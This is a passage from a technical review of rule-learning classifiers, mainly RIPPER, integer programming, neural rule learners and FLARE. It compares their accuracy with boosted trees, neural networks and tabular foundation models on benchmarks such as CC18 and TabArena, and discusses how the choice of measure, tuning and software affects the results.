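- A rule covers a positive example only if it contains none of the conditions that the example fails. If no rule covers the example, that is one error.
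- A negative example must fail at least one condition in every rule. Otherwise, that is one error.

The solver minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each condition. The penalty is 0.06 × √(n/m), where n is the number of examples and m the number of possible conditions. With 900 examples and 25 possible conditions, the penalty for each condition is equivalent to 0.36 errors. A rule with three conditions adds a penalty of 1.08, so it has to prevent at least two errors to lower the total. Because the solver searches over whole combinations of conditions, it can also find exclusive-or rules, which greedy search misses.

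Pammer and colleagues compared their method with RIPPER, CART and LORD, a newer program that learns large sets of locally optimal rules. They used nine small tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of test data. The table gives accuracy in tenfold cross-validation:

| Data set | Time limit (seconds) | Integer programming | RIPPER | CART | LORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 300 | 96.0% | 94.3% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
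| Car evaluation | 1,200 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Chess endgames | 7,200 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Monk-1 | 30 | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Monk-2 | 180 | 100% | 73.5% | 97.8% | 87.2% |
| Monk-3 | 1,800 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Mushrooms | 600 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 600 | 100% | 97.9% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| Congressional votes | 200 | 96.6% | 94.9% | 95.6% | 95.4% |

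Integer programming was the most accurate method or tied for first place on every table, with an average accuracy of almost 99%. A method based on a logic solver came second at 97.5%, ahead of CART at 97.3%, LORD at 96.8% and RIPPER at 94.3%.

Most of RIPPER's deficit comes from Monk-1 and Monk-2, artificial datasets that describe robots by six attributes. In Monk-2, a robot is positive if exactly two of its attributes have their first value, so a single condition is a weak predictor of the class. Without these two datasets, the gap between RIPPER and integer programming shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.2. Greedy search can't fully explain RIPPER's low accuracy on them, because CART is also greedy and gets 100% on Monk-1 and 97.8% on Monk-2. RIPPER's pruning and stopping test may be responsible, since Monk-2 needs many rules that each cover few examples.

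The method is much slower than greedy search and doesn't scale well. Pammer and colleagues also tried it on census data with more than 48,000 people and 130 yes-or-no columns, to predict who earns more than $50,000. After 15 minutes, the solver's accuracy was 76.1%, the same as predicting the lower income for everyone. After two hours it was 80.3%, still below RIPPER's roughly 84.4%.

The solver did better when it started from RIPPER's rules, reaching 84.8% after five minutes and 85.2% after two hours. Excluding 70% of the conditions that RIPPER hadn't used raised this to 85.5%. So on a large table, the best result came from using exact optimisation to improve a greedy solution by about one point.

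*Interpretable optimisation-based approach for hyper-box classification* (Liapis, Tsoka and Papageorgiou, 2025) reports a similar gap on 20 data sets. Its program, HOPE, treats each rule as a box with a lower and an upper limit on each column. Boxes for different classes cannot overlap, and a case outside every box gets the class of the nearest one. The solver minimises the training error plus a penalty for every limit that a rule uses.

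HOPE averaged 80.9% accuracy with up to 16 rules, compared with 79.5% for JRip, Weka's version of RIPPER. In the four-rule comparison, HOPE averaged 75.0% and JRip 77.7%, but this comparison favoured JRip, which had no limit on its total number of rules. One of the tables has seven classes, which four rules can't cover.

Liapis and colleagues also ran wittgenstein, the Python version of RIPPER, which averaged only 73.6%. That is almost six points below JRip, about four times the gap between JRip and HOPE. They allowed wittgenstein at most four rules per class, which may explain part of the difference.

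### Why a yes-or-no condition has no slope

A neural network learns by *gradient descent*. For each adjustable number in the network, the training program calculates how the error would change if that number were slightly larger. The list of these rates of change is the *gradient*. The program then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the error.

For ordinary rules, the slope of the error is almost always zero. Suppose a rule contains the condition "age at least 39.5" and the only person in the data aged between 39 and 41 is 40. Raising the threshold to 39.6 changes no prediction, so the error stays the same. Raising it past 40 changes one prediction, so the error jumps. Neither the flat stretch nor the jump gives gradient descent a direction to move in. Choosing which conditions to include poses the same problem, because a rule either contains a condition or doesn't.

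One solution is to let a rule contain a condition partly. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, describe networks in which each neuron stands for an "and" or an "or". In an "and" neuron, each condition has a weight w, where 1 means that the rule contains the condition and 0 that it doesn't. If x is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails, the neuron's output is the product of

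1 − w × (1 − x)

over all the conditions. A condition that holds contributes a factor of 1, whatever its weight. A condition that fails contributes 1 − w, so it blocks the rule completely if its weight is 1 and has no effect if its weight is 0.

Suppose a neuron for a disease has these weights, and a patient has a fever but no cough and doesn't smoke:

| Condition | Weight | Holds? | Factor | Slope of the output |
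|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Cough | 0.8 | no | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Smoker | 0.1 | no | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The output is 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the patient has the disease, the output should be higher. Lowering the weight of "cough" by 0.1 raises the output to 0.27, while lowering the weight of "smoker" by 0.1 raises it only to 0.20. Training therefore mainly reduces the weight of "cough". If the patient is healthy, training raises both weights, which makes the rule stricter. The weight of "fever" doesn't change because this patient gives no evidence about it. A second layer with an "or" neuron combines the rules into a rule set.

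This makes the weights harder to train, because the slope for each weight is the product of all the other factors and is close to zero in a neuron with many partly included conditions. With 20 failed conditions of weight 0.5, each slope is 0.5 to the power of 19, or about 0.000002. Partial rules are also hard to read, and rounding their weights to 0 or 1 changes the predictions. In the example, rounding gives the rule "fever and cough", which outputs 0 for this patient instead of 0.18.

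### Three workarounds and four learners

The *straight-through estimator* uses the rounded weights to make predictions but keeps the unrounded ones in memory. To calculate the gradient, it treats the rounding step as smooth. A weight of 0.6 counts as 1, but if gradient updates keep lowering it, it eventually drops below 0.5 and the condition disappears from the rule. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) introduced DR-Net, which uses this method to learn a rule set with one layer of "and" neurons and an "or" at the end. Unlike CORELS, DR-Net doesn't need a list of ready-made rules.

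RL-Net, by Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen, adds a fixed layer that lets a rule apply only if no earlier rule does, which turns the rule set into a rule list. *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) used both DR-Net and RL-Net to recognise hand gestures from radar signals. The researchers dropped DR-Net because its rules for different gestures overlapped. RL-Net reached about 90% with short rule lists, but training tended to suppress the rules near the top of the list.

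*Gradient grafting* runs two versions of the network, one with rounded weights and one with unrounded weights. It measures the error in the rounded version's predictions and sends the correction back through the unrounded version. Wang and colleagues developed it for RRL (Rule-based Representation Learner), whose last layer adds up weighted rules instead of joining them with "or".

The third method, *annealing*, starts with soft conditions and makes them sharper during training. At first, "age at least 40" might hold to a degree of 0.6 for someone aged 42 and 0.4 for someone aged 38. By the end, the degrees are close to 1 and 0. NeuRules, by Xu, Walter and Vreeken, uses annealing to learn the thresholds, the choice of conditions and the order of its rule list together.

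None of these methods is guaranteed to find the right rules. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) tested RRL on artificial data in which an example is positive if a or b is true, c is false, and d is true. RRL learned the rules "a and b and d", "a and d", and "b", which all omit the condition on c. Giving RRL negated conditions such as "c is false" did not fix this, but the paper's own network recovered the two correct rules.

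*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* tested whether the workaround is what limits these programs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained each program with the others' methods on 42 tables and measured macro-F1, the average of F1 over the classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. DR-Net improved from 58.0 to 63.2 with gradient grafting. For RRL, RL-Net and NeuRules, no other method was significantly better than their own. RRL fell from 66.8 to 31.1 with the straight-through estimator because it almost stopped learning. A poor choice of method can make a program much worse, but changing the method does not make any of them strong.

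### Keeping the rules and changing their weights

To separate the search for rules from the way a program combines them, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, in the same study, turned each of a program's finished rules into a column that is 1 for the examples it covers and 0 for the rest. They then fitted a *logistic regression* to these columns, a standard method that gives each column a weight for each class and adds up the weights. As a control, they repeated this with random rules of the same size. GradTree is a decision-tree learner trained by gradient descent.

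| Program | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules of the same size, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |

Giving the rules new weights raised the average score of all four programs, though DR-Net's gain was not statistically significant. RRL improved by 4.3 points even though its rules already had weights, so RRL had not learned good weights during training.

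Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also built 30 completely random decision trees, turned their branches into rules and fitted only the weights. These random rules scored 72.2, more than the rules from any of the four programs, even after those rules were given new weights. They conclude from this and similar tests that most of a rule learner's accuracy comes from how it weights its rules.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the random trees supplied up to 960 rules, enough for logistic regression to find some that are useful by chance. When the number and length of the rules were the same, learned rules beat random ones by 5 to 14 points, more than any program gained from new weights. Searching for good rules therefore matters a great deal if the rule set has to be small.

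The gain from new weights may also come from the logistic regression giving small classes as much influence as large ones, since macro-F1 counts all classes equally. The study does not show how much RRL would have gained without this adjustment. It also did not fit new weights to RIPPER's rules, which would have been the most direct test of whether RIPPER loses accuracy when it searches for rules or when it predicts with them.

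### FLARE: points from every rule

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used their conclusion to design a new program, FLARE (Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence), so they have an interest in it. FLARE describes each numeric column by seven overlapping labels, from "very low" to "very high". As in FURIA, a condition can hold partly, and a rule's degree is the product of the degrees of its conditions. Each rule has points for each class, and the score of class c is

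score(c) = starting value(c) + sum over all rules of points(rule, c) × degree(rule)

The model predicts the class with the highest score. SLIPPER also adds up weighted rules, but it fixes each rule's weight when it learns that rule. FLARE instead trains all the rules and points together, using gradient grafting to choose the conditions.

The study gives an example from the census data. A 27-year-old woman has a master's degree, has never married, doesn't live in a family and works 40 hours a week. With two classes, the points for one can simply count against the other, so positive points here mean an income of at most $50,000:

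| Rule | Points | Degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.13 |
| Not in a family | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| Young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Postgraduate education | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Young or younger, never married, hours at most "fairly high" | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Hours at most "low" | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
| 29 other rules | | at most 0.10 | about +0.5 |
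| Total | | | +2.85 |

FLARE predicts the lower income. A reader can see which facts affected the prediction and by how much, but unlike in RIPPER's list, no single rule gives the reason. Even in this small version, the complete explanation involves 35 rules.

The larger version averages eight models with 120 rules each. After duplicates are merged, it has about 269 different rules on average, roughly eight times the 33 in the small version, and the score rises by 3.2 points, from 74.0 to 77.2. Most of the gain comes from averaging several models. In a step-by-step test, merging eight models added 2.4 points, while adding 20 rules with up to two conditions to a single model had added 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

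Some of the other tests show directly that combining rules matters. When FLARE used only the five rules with the largest degrees for each prediction, its score fell by 3.2 points. When each rule could give points to only one class, as in RIPPER, the score fell by 5 to 28 points on the multi-class tables and hardly changed on the one two-class table. This second test covered only four tables, however, and a program designed for single-class rules might lose less.

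### When the search still matters

FLARE benefits from search. A single model with 100 one-condition rules scored 71.3 when the rules were random and 73.6 when FLARE searched for them. Using every possible one-condition rule raised the score to 74.2. Search is unnecessary for rules this short because a program can list them all, but longer rules are too numerous to list.

Search is also essential in tables with thousands of columns. In one task, FLARE sorted scientific papers by topic, using their words and citation links. On the Cora collection, search raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 70.6% with one way of describing the papers, and from 51.7% to 72.6% with another. Any given word is missing from most papers, so a rule that requires a random combination of words almost never applies, and changing its weight can't make it useful.

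A good search can also make a set of weighted rules small enough for a person to read while keeping most of its accuracy. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from survey answers. Boosted trees with 32,000 rules explained 55% of the variation in income in new data, while a single tree with four rules explained 28%. They used an optimisation method to choose and shorten ten of the 32,000 rules and fit their weights, and these ten rules explained 50%.

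Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the rules are correct. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez created four artificial tasks in which a known combination of conditions defines each class. Their study reports a perfect score for FLARE on all four, with or without search. In one version, the rules found by search exactly matched 90% of the true combinations, while random rules matched 42%. The weights made up for the missing combinations in the predictions, but someone reading the random rules would not have found most of the true definitions.

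## Accuracy against neural networks and boosted trees on tabular data

Most of the comparisons so far have been between rule learners, or between rule learners and single decision trees. Someone deciding whether to use readable rules also needs to know how much less accurate they are than the most accurate methods. On tabular data, the usual standard is *boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The best-known implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

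### RIPPER on 42 tables

*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, the November 2026 study that introduced FLARE, reports the broadest recent test that includes RIPPER. It uses 42 tables from OpenML-CC18, a public collection of classification problems. The tables have 500 to 67,557 rows, 4 to 118 columns and 2 to 11 classes, and include the German credit, tic-tac-toe and census data from earlier sections.

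The researchers ran fivefold cross-validation with three random seeds. In each fold, they tuned every program by trying up to 30 combinations of settings for at most an hour. They trained with each combination on 80% of the training data and kept the one with the highest macro-F1 on the other 20%. For RIPPER, they varied the number of revision rounds (1 to 3), the share of data used for pruning (20% to 50%) and the margin before stopping (16 to 128 bits).

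Macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight. The last column gives each method's average rank among the 20 methods tested, where 1 is best. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data. EBM (explainable boosting machine) is an additive model, a type discussed below.

| Method | Kind of model | Macro-F1 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 78.8 | 3.3 |
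| LightGBM | boosted trees | 78.7 | 3.9 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 78.7 | 4.2 |
| EBM | additive model | 77.9 | 4.8 |
| Random forest | many trees | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| FLARE | weighted rules | 77.7 | 5.3 |
| RuleFit | weighted rules and columns | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| Logistic regression | weighted columns | 73.7 | 8.9 |
| CART | one decision tree | 73.5 | 10.7 |
| RRL | neural rule learner | 70.0 | 14.0 |
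| CLASSY | rule list | 68.6 | 14.1 |
| RIPPER | rule list | 66.6 | 16.0 |
| DR-Net | neural rule learner | 66.1 | 15.0 |
| RL-Net | neural rule learner | 65.9 | 15.9 |
| CORELS | rule list | 65.9 | 16.6 |
| NeuRules | neural rule learner | 65.8 | 15.5 |

RIPPER is about 12 points behind all three boosted-tree programs and about 7 points behind logistic regression and a single decision tree, which are old and fairly readable methods. FLARE beat RIPPER by more than half a point on each of the 42 tables.

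RIPPER performs about as well as DR-Net, RL-Net and NeuRules. Its average score is slightly higher than theirs and its average rank slightly worse, and the study reports no significance test between them. These three programs learn the way neural networks do, but they produce a set or list of rules, so a tie with them doesn't mean that RIPPER matches an ordinary neural network. The CC18 comparison includes no ordinary neural network.

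The neural rule learners also take longer than RIPPER. With default settings, one fold of the median table took RIPPER 2.2 seconds, NeuRules 35, DR-Net 95 and RL-Net 334. RIPPER was faster despite running on a single processor thread, while the programs that needed a graphics processor had one. Speed was the main reason to prefer RIPPER over C4.5rules in 1995, but boosted trees are now faster than RIPPER, with XGBoost taking 0.2 seconds.

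### Why RIPPER does so badly on TabArena

The study also used TabArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. Its 51 data sets were chosen from 1,053 candidates (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Thirty have two classes, 8 have more than two, and 13 involve predicting a number instead of a class (*Position*, 2026). The FLARE researchers ran the rule learners on the 38 classification tasks with default settings, and took the scores for boosted trees, random forests, EBM and logistic regression from TabArena's published results.

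TabArena scores the two-class tasks by *ROC AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks cases. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. This is a sensible measure if, for example, a company wants to call the customers most likely to leave but can make only a limited number of calls.

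A program that outputs only a class creates a great many ties. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers leave, and a rule set covers 40 of them along with 20 who stay. It is right about 920 customers, or 92%. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a customer who leaves and one who stays:

- In 40 × 880 = 35,200 pairs, the rules cover only the customer who leaves. These count in full.
- In 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, the rules cover both customers. These are ties.
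- In 60 × 880 = 52,800 pairs, the rules cover neither. These are ties too.
- In the remaining 1,200 pairs, the rules cover only the customer who stays. These count for nothing.

The AUC is (35,200 + 400 + 26,400)/90,000, or 0.69. Suppose another model makes the same yes-or-no predictions, and so has the same accuracy, but also gives every customer a score. If it ranks the right customer higher in three quarters of the 52,800 pairs that the rules leave tied, its AUC is 0.84.

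Scoring each covered customer by the precision of the matching rule would hardly help, because it could break only the 800 ties between covered customers. Most ties are between customers whom no rule covers. A rule list gives all of them the same score, while models that add up weak evidence can still rank them.

These are the average AUCs on the 30 two-class tasks in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*:

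| Method | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.850 |
| EBM | 0.844 |
| XGBoost | 0.842 |
| LightGBM | 0.841 |
| Random forest | 0.828 |
| FLARE | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 |
| RRL | 0.767 |
| NeuRules | 0.739 |
| RL-Net | 0.692 |
| CART | 0.668 |
| RIPPER | 0.654 |
| DR-Net | 0.628 |
| CORELS | 0.613 |

When a classifier outputs only a class, its AUC is the average of the share of positives it finds and the share of negatives it correctly rejects. RIPPER's AUC of 0.654 therefore means these shares average about 65%. For example, if its rules correctly rejected 95% of the negatives, they found only about 36% of the positives.

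CART's scores suggest that much of the gap comes from a lack of scores between 0 and 1 rather than from wrong classes. On CC18, CART was level with logistic regression and 7 points ahead of RIPPER. Here it is far below logistic regression and almost level with RIPPER. With default settings, CART keeps splitting until nearly every leaf contains a single class, so it too gives most cases a score of 0 or 1.

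For tasks with more than two classes, TabArena uses *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, averaged over all cases. A program that outputs only one class in effect gives the others a probability of zero, so a single mistake makes its log-loss infinite. The study therefore doesn't report RIPPER's log-loss and uses it only to compute the ranking. RIPPER's average rank over all 38 tasks was 16.9 out of 20, and CatBoost's was 1.6.

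AUC is a fair test of RIPPER for someone who has to rank patients or customers, because a plain rule list ranks them less well. But the AUC difference between 0.654 and 0.850 exaggerates the loss when the user only needs a yes or no.

### Neural networks and foundation models in late 2026

*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists the methods that TabArena evaluates. They include boosted trees, ordinary neural networks such as RealMLP and TabM, and *tabular foundation models*, but no rule learners. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. A user gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to classify, and it predicts the classes of the latter without further training.

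TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should win ten of their comparisons for each one it loses. In November 2026 the largest of three models described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) led with 1,962 points, followed by LimiX-2, another foundation model, with 1,952. That lead is too small to be meaningful, and the Kumo model won only 49% of their direct comparisons.

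The gap to older methods is much larger. Even the smallest Kumo model was more than 300 points ahead of the best ordinary networks and boosted trees, although those benefited from tuning and from averaging several models. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons.

Foundation models also held the top places on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets, in October 2026, ahead of tuned versions of RealMLP and TabM, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). The newest foundation models had a win rate of about 83% against boosted trees and tuned neural networks on the 189 classification tasks in TabBench V2, according to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*.

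*The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, from the same newsletter, warns that researchers from the laboratory behind TabPFN, a family of foundation models, also help run TabArena. This matters less for the general result, because models from other developers now lead the ranking and other benchmarks show the same result.

Ordinary neural networks no longer trail boosted trees either. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena's scores for its 36 smaller data sets as of June 2026. RealMLP scored 1,483 points, LightGBM 1,389, CatBoost 1,362 and XGBoost 1,324. RealMLP's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons between the two.

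These leaderboards don't include RIPPER, so it can only be compared with the best neural networks indirectly, through boosted trees. RIPPER is much less accurate than boosted trees, and the best neural networks match or beat boosted trees. RIPPER is therefore probably at least as far behind a good neural network as it is behind boosted trees, and further behind a foundation model.

### Two direct comparisons with neural networks

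Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested an ordinary neural network and several rule learners on 30 tables. They did not test RIPPER itself, and the closest relative they tested is FURIA, a version of RIPPER with soft thresholds and voting rules. Their program, FERL, builds a decision tree with soft thresholds and gives no answer when it has too little evidence. The neural network, EDL (evidential deep learning), also estimates how much evidence it has.

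| Method | Accuracy | Rules or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6% | |
| Boosted trees | 85.6% | |
| EDL (neural network) | 84.7% | |
| FERL, largest version | 83.2% | 143 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | |
| CART | 79.8% | 175 |
| NeuRules | 79.3% | 19 |
| FURIA | 78.5% | 69 |
| FERL, smallest version | 77.8% | 6 |
| RL-Net | 74.8% | 195 |

FURIA was 6.2 points behind the neural network and 7.1 behind the boosted trees. In its original test on 45 data sets, FURIA was 2.7 points more accurate than RIPPER. If the same difference held here, RIPPER would be about 9 points behind the neural network, but this is a rough guess because the data sets differ.

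The set-up may have put rule learners at a disadvantage. The researchers reserved a quarter of each training fold for another part of the experiment, so every program learned from only 60% of the table. A short rule set can still do fairly well. FERL's smallest version, with only six rules, was 0.4 points behind C4.5, whose trees averaged 254 leaves.

In *An Explainable Hybrid Machine Learning Approach Based on MPSO-XGBoost*, Barut, Demirol and colleagues (2026) tested RIPPER against neural networks. The task was to predict whether almond trees in eastern Türkiye would have a low (up to two), medium (three to five) or high (six or more) number of sawfly larvae. Their table has 1,645 observations from 2020 to 2022 and 15 columns, including temperature, humidity, date, and the age and height of the tree.

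In fivefold cross-validation, the four rule methods (RIPPER, IREP, C4.5rules and RuleFit) correctly classified 70.5% to 74.4% of the observations. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, reached 76.7%, a multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) 77.3%, and XGBoost 79.2%. The best rule method was 2.3 percentage points behind TabNet and 4.8 behind XGBoost.

This gap is much smaller than the one on CC18, but it comes from a single table, and Barut and colleagues ran no significance test. Their random folds may also overstate the accuracy of the more flexible models. They note that random folds can give overly optimistic results when repeated observations of the same unit fall in both the training and test data, and they visited the same orchards many times. A flexible model might therefore partly recognise individual trees from their age, height and width, which wouldn't help in a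 new orchard.

### Interpretable models that do keep up

Other studies conclude that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned every model extensively, with 68,500 runs in total, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

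Their interpretable models are all *generalized additive models*. Such a model learns a curve for each column and adds up the values, so that a patient's risk might be

score = starting value + f(age) + g(blood pressure) + h(weight)

A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, that risk rises slowly until age 60 and then faster. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. EBM builds its curves from small boosted trees and can add terms for pairs of columns.

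The FLARE study supports this conclusion for EBM. On CC18, EBM was 0.9 points behind CatBoost, and on the two-class TabArena tasks it was slightly ahead of XGBoost and LightGBM. RIPPER did far worse in the same tests. An interpretable model can therefore be nearly as accurate as boosted trees, but these results don't show that a rule list can be. EBM also explains a prediction differently, by combining a contribution from every column, while RIPPER gives a single short rule.

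*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 real two-class tables. Two were additive models, EBM and a neural version called IGANN. The others were logistic regression, ordinary decision trees with a maximum depth of six, GOSDT (which searches for provably optimal small trees), naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes was clearly worse, but the researchers found no stable order among the other five.

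They also tried to predict which classifier would do better on a table from properties such as its size, class balance and class overlap. The predictions were almost useless, so the practical way to choose among these methods is to test several on the data in question.

But the study can't show that interpretable models match black boxes, because it did not test boosted trees or ordinary neural networks. It also did not test any rule lists or rule sets. Its closest models to RIPPER are GOSDT and small decision trees, and the 7-point gap between CART and RIPPER on CC18 suggests that trees and RIPPER should not be treated as equivalent. Neither Kruschel and colleagues nor Billa and colleagues provide evidence about RIPPER's accuracy.

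Before these studies, David Hand had found that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI data sets. This finding was already more than 15 years old when *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cited it. In 2014 Fernández-Delgado and colleagues compared 179 classifiers, including JRip and several neural networks, on 121 data sets, and random forests did best. Both results predate today's boosted trees and foundation models, so they are weak evidence about the current gap.

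### How the measure changes the result

RIPPER trails by anywhere from a few points to 12, depending on the study. In the 4,510-run comparison of interpretable learners, the closest stand-in for RIPPER had an error rate only about two percentage points higher than that of the best methods. The gap varies partly because the studies use different measures, which matters especially when one class is rare.

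Of the same 1,000 customers, 100 leave. Rule set A, the earlier one, covers 40 who leave and 20 who stay. Rule set B is broader and covers 70 who leave and 80 who stay.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stays" for everyone | 90% | 47.4 | 0.50 |
| Rule set A | 92% | 72.8 | 0.69 |
| Rule set B | 89% | 74.9 | 0.81 |

B has the lowest accuracy of the three, lower even than having no rules, but the highest macro-F1 and AUC. RIPPER learns rules like A because its description length counts a missed customer and a false alarm as one error each.

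Many other programs can learn models like B if the user gives the rare class more weight. In the CC18 test, the hyperparameter search could turn on this weighting for boosted trees, random forests, EBM, logistic regression, CART and FLARE, but not for RIPPER, CORELS, CLASSY or the neural rule learners. The search also chose settings by macro-F1, which rewards such weighting.

The lack of class weights therefore probably explains some of RIPPER's deficit, but not all of it. RuleFit had no class weights in the search either and scored 74.4, almost 8 points more than RIPPER. FIGS, which adds up the predictions of a few small trees, also had none and scored 72.6.

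The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. On TabArena's two-class tasks, RRL had a higher AUC than RL-Net, 0.767 against 0.692. But when the FLARE researchers calculated macro-F1 on all 38 classification tasks, RL-Net scored 64.0 and RRL 62.8. How a benchmark combines its results also matters. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) counts five summary scores on TabArena's leaderboard, including Elo, average rank and average error.

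### Tuning and software

Tuning can change a score by more than the differences between rule learners. These are the CC18 scores of the neural rule learners with their default settings and after the search:

| Program | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| NeuRules | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 66.1 |

With RIPPER tuned and DR-Net at its default settings, RIPPER would have been almost 9 points ahead instead of level. The FLARE study gives no default score for RIPPER on CC18, so we can't tell how much RIPPER gained from tuning.

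The choice of software may matter just as much. The CC18 and TabArena tests used the Python program wittgenstein for RIPPER, and it differs from Cohen's algorithm in two ways that could lower its accuracy. It sorts each numeric column into a limited number of ranges (5 to 15 in the CC18 search), whereas Cohen's program tries every value as a threshold. It also handles only two classes, and 14 of the 42 tables have more.

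For those tables, the researchers trained a separate rule set for each class against all the others. If no rule set matched a case, or several did, they chose the most common of the possible classes. Cohen's ordered rule list never produces such conflicts.

*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* ran wittgenstein with default settings on ten UCI tables. Its average accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 81.8% for CART. Almost the whole difference comes from two tables:

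| Data | RIPPER (wittgenstein) | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Ring (artificial, 20 numeric columns) | 60.6% | 88.2% |
| Hepatitis (155 patients) | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Average of the other eight | 80.3% | 80.7% |

On hepatitis, wittgenstein did worse than predicting survival for every patient, which would be right about four times in five. A failure this large suggests a problem with the program or its settings, not just a limit of short rules. On the other eight tables, RIPPER and CART were nearly equal in accuracy, as expected from Cohen's 1995 results, in which RIPPER was about as accurate as C4.5's decision trees.

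The test by Liapis and colleagues also supports this. Wittgenstein, limited to four rules per class, was almost six points less accurate than JRip. If even half of that difference came from the program itself, JRip would have done noticeably better than the RIPPER version in the CC18 table. It would probably still have trailed the boosted trees, which were 12 points ahead of that version.

The three benchmarks of FLARE, FERL and the fuzzy tree learner also share two authors, who were testing their own programs and so had little reason to look for the best available version of RIPPER. Running JRip on the same 42 tables, with the same folds and with class weights, would show how much of the gap is due to the algorithm itself.

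## When a short rule set is enough and when it is not

A short rule set can match a neural network when the true pattern consists of a few rules, or when outcomes depend so much on chance that no method can predict them much better. Many tabular datasets fit neither description, and on those a short rule set loses accuracy however well the learner searches for rules.

### When the true pattern is a rule set

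In the tic-tac-toe data, each example is a finished board, and the task is to decide whether X has won. X wins if it holds all three squares of a row, a column or a diagonal. These eight rules, with three conditions each, classify every board correctly, so no other method can be more accurate.

Perreault and colleagues tested whether their Neural Logic Networks (NLNs), which are built from "and" and "or" neurons, find such rules. After training, the program rounds the weights one at a time, keeping whichever value gives the lower training error, and deletes every unnecessary condition. The table gives averages from fivefold cross-validation. RRL is the neural rule learner that adds up weighted rules.

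| Data | Exact rule set | NLN: F1 | NLN: rules | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 8 rules, 3 conditions each | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgames | unknown | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 | 99.3 |
| Monk-2 | 15 rules, 6 conditions each | 79.2 | 19 | 95.3 | 101 | 87.9 |
| Balance scale | no short one | 53.8 | 72 | 78.8 | 169 | 66.9 |

On tic-tac-toe, the NLN recovered exactly the eight true rules. RRL also classified every board correctly, but its 314 rules included only three quarters of the true ones. On the chess data, nine rules performed as well as boosted trees. RRL's scores may not be fully comparable with the others. It beat XGBoost by ten points on census data in this study but was well behind it in the FLARE benchmark, so the programs may calculate F1 differently.

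Monk-2 also has an exact rule set, but it is long. A robot is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. There are 15 pairs of attributes, and each pair needs its own rule, which must also exclude the first value of the other four attributes. Of the 432 robots, 142 are positive. One rule covers 24 of them, but the others cover only 4 to 12 each, so RIPPER's pruning set would contain about one to four positive robots for each of those rules. The NLN found just over half of the true rules.

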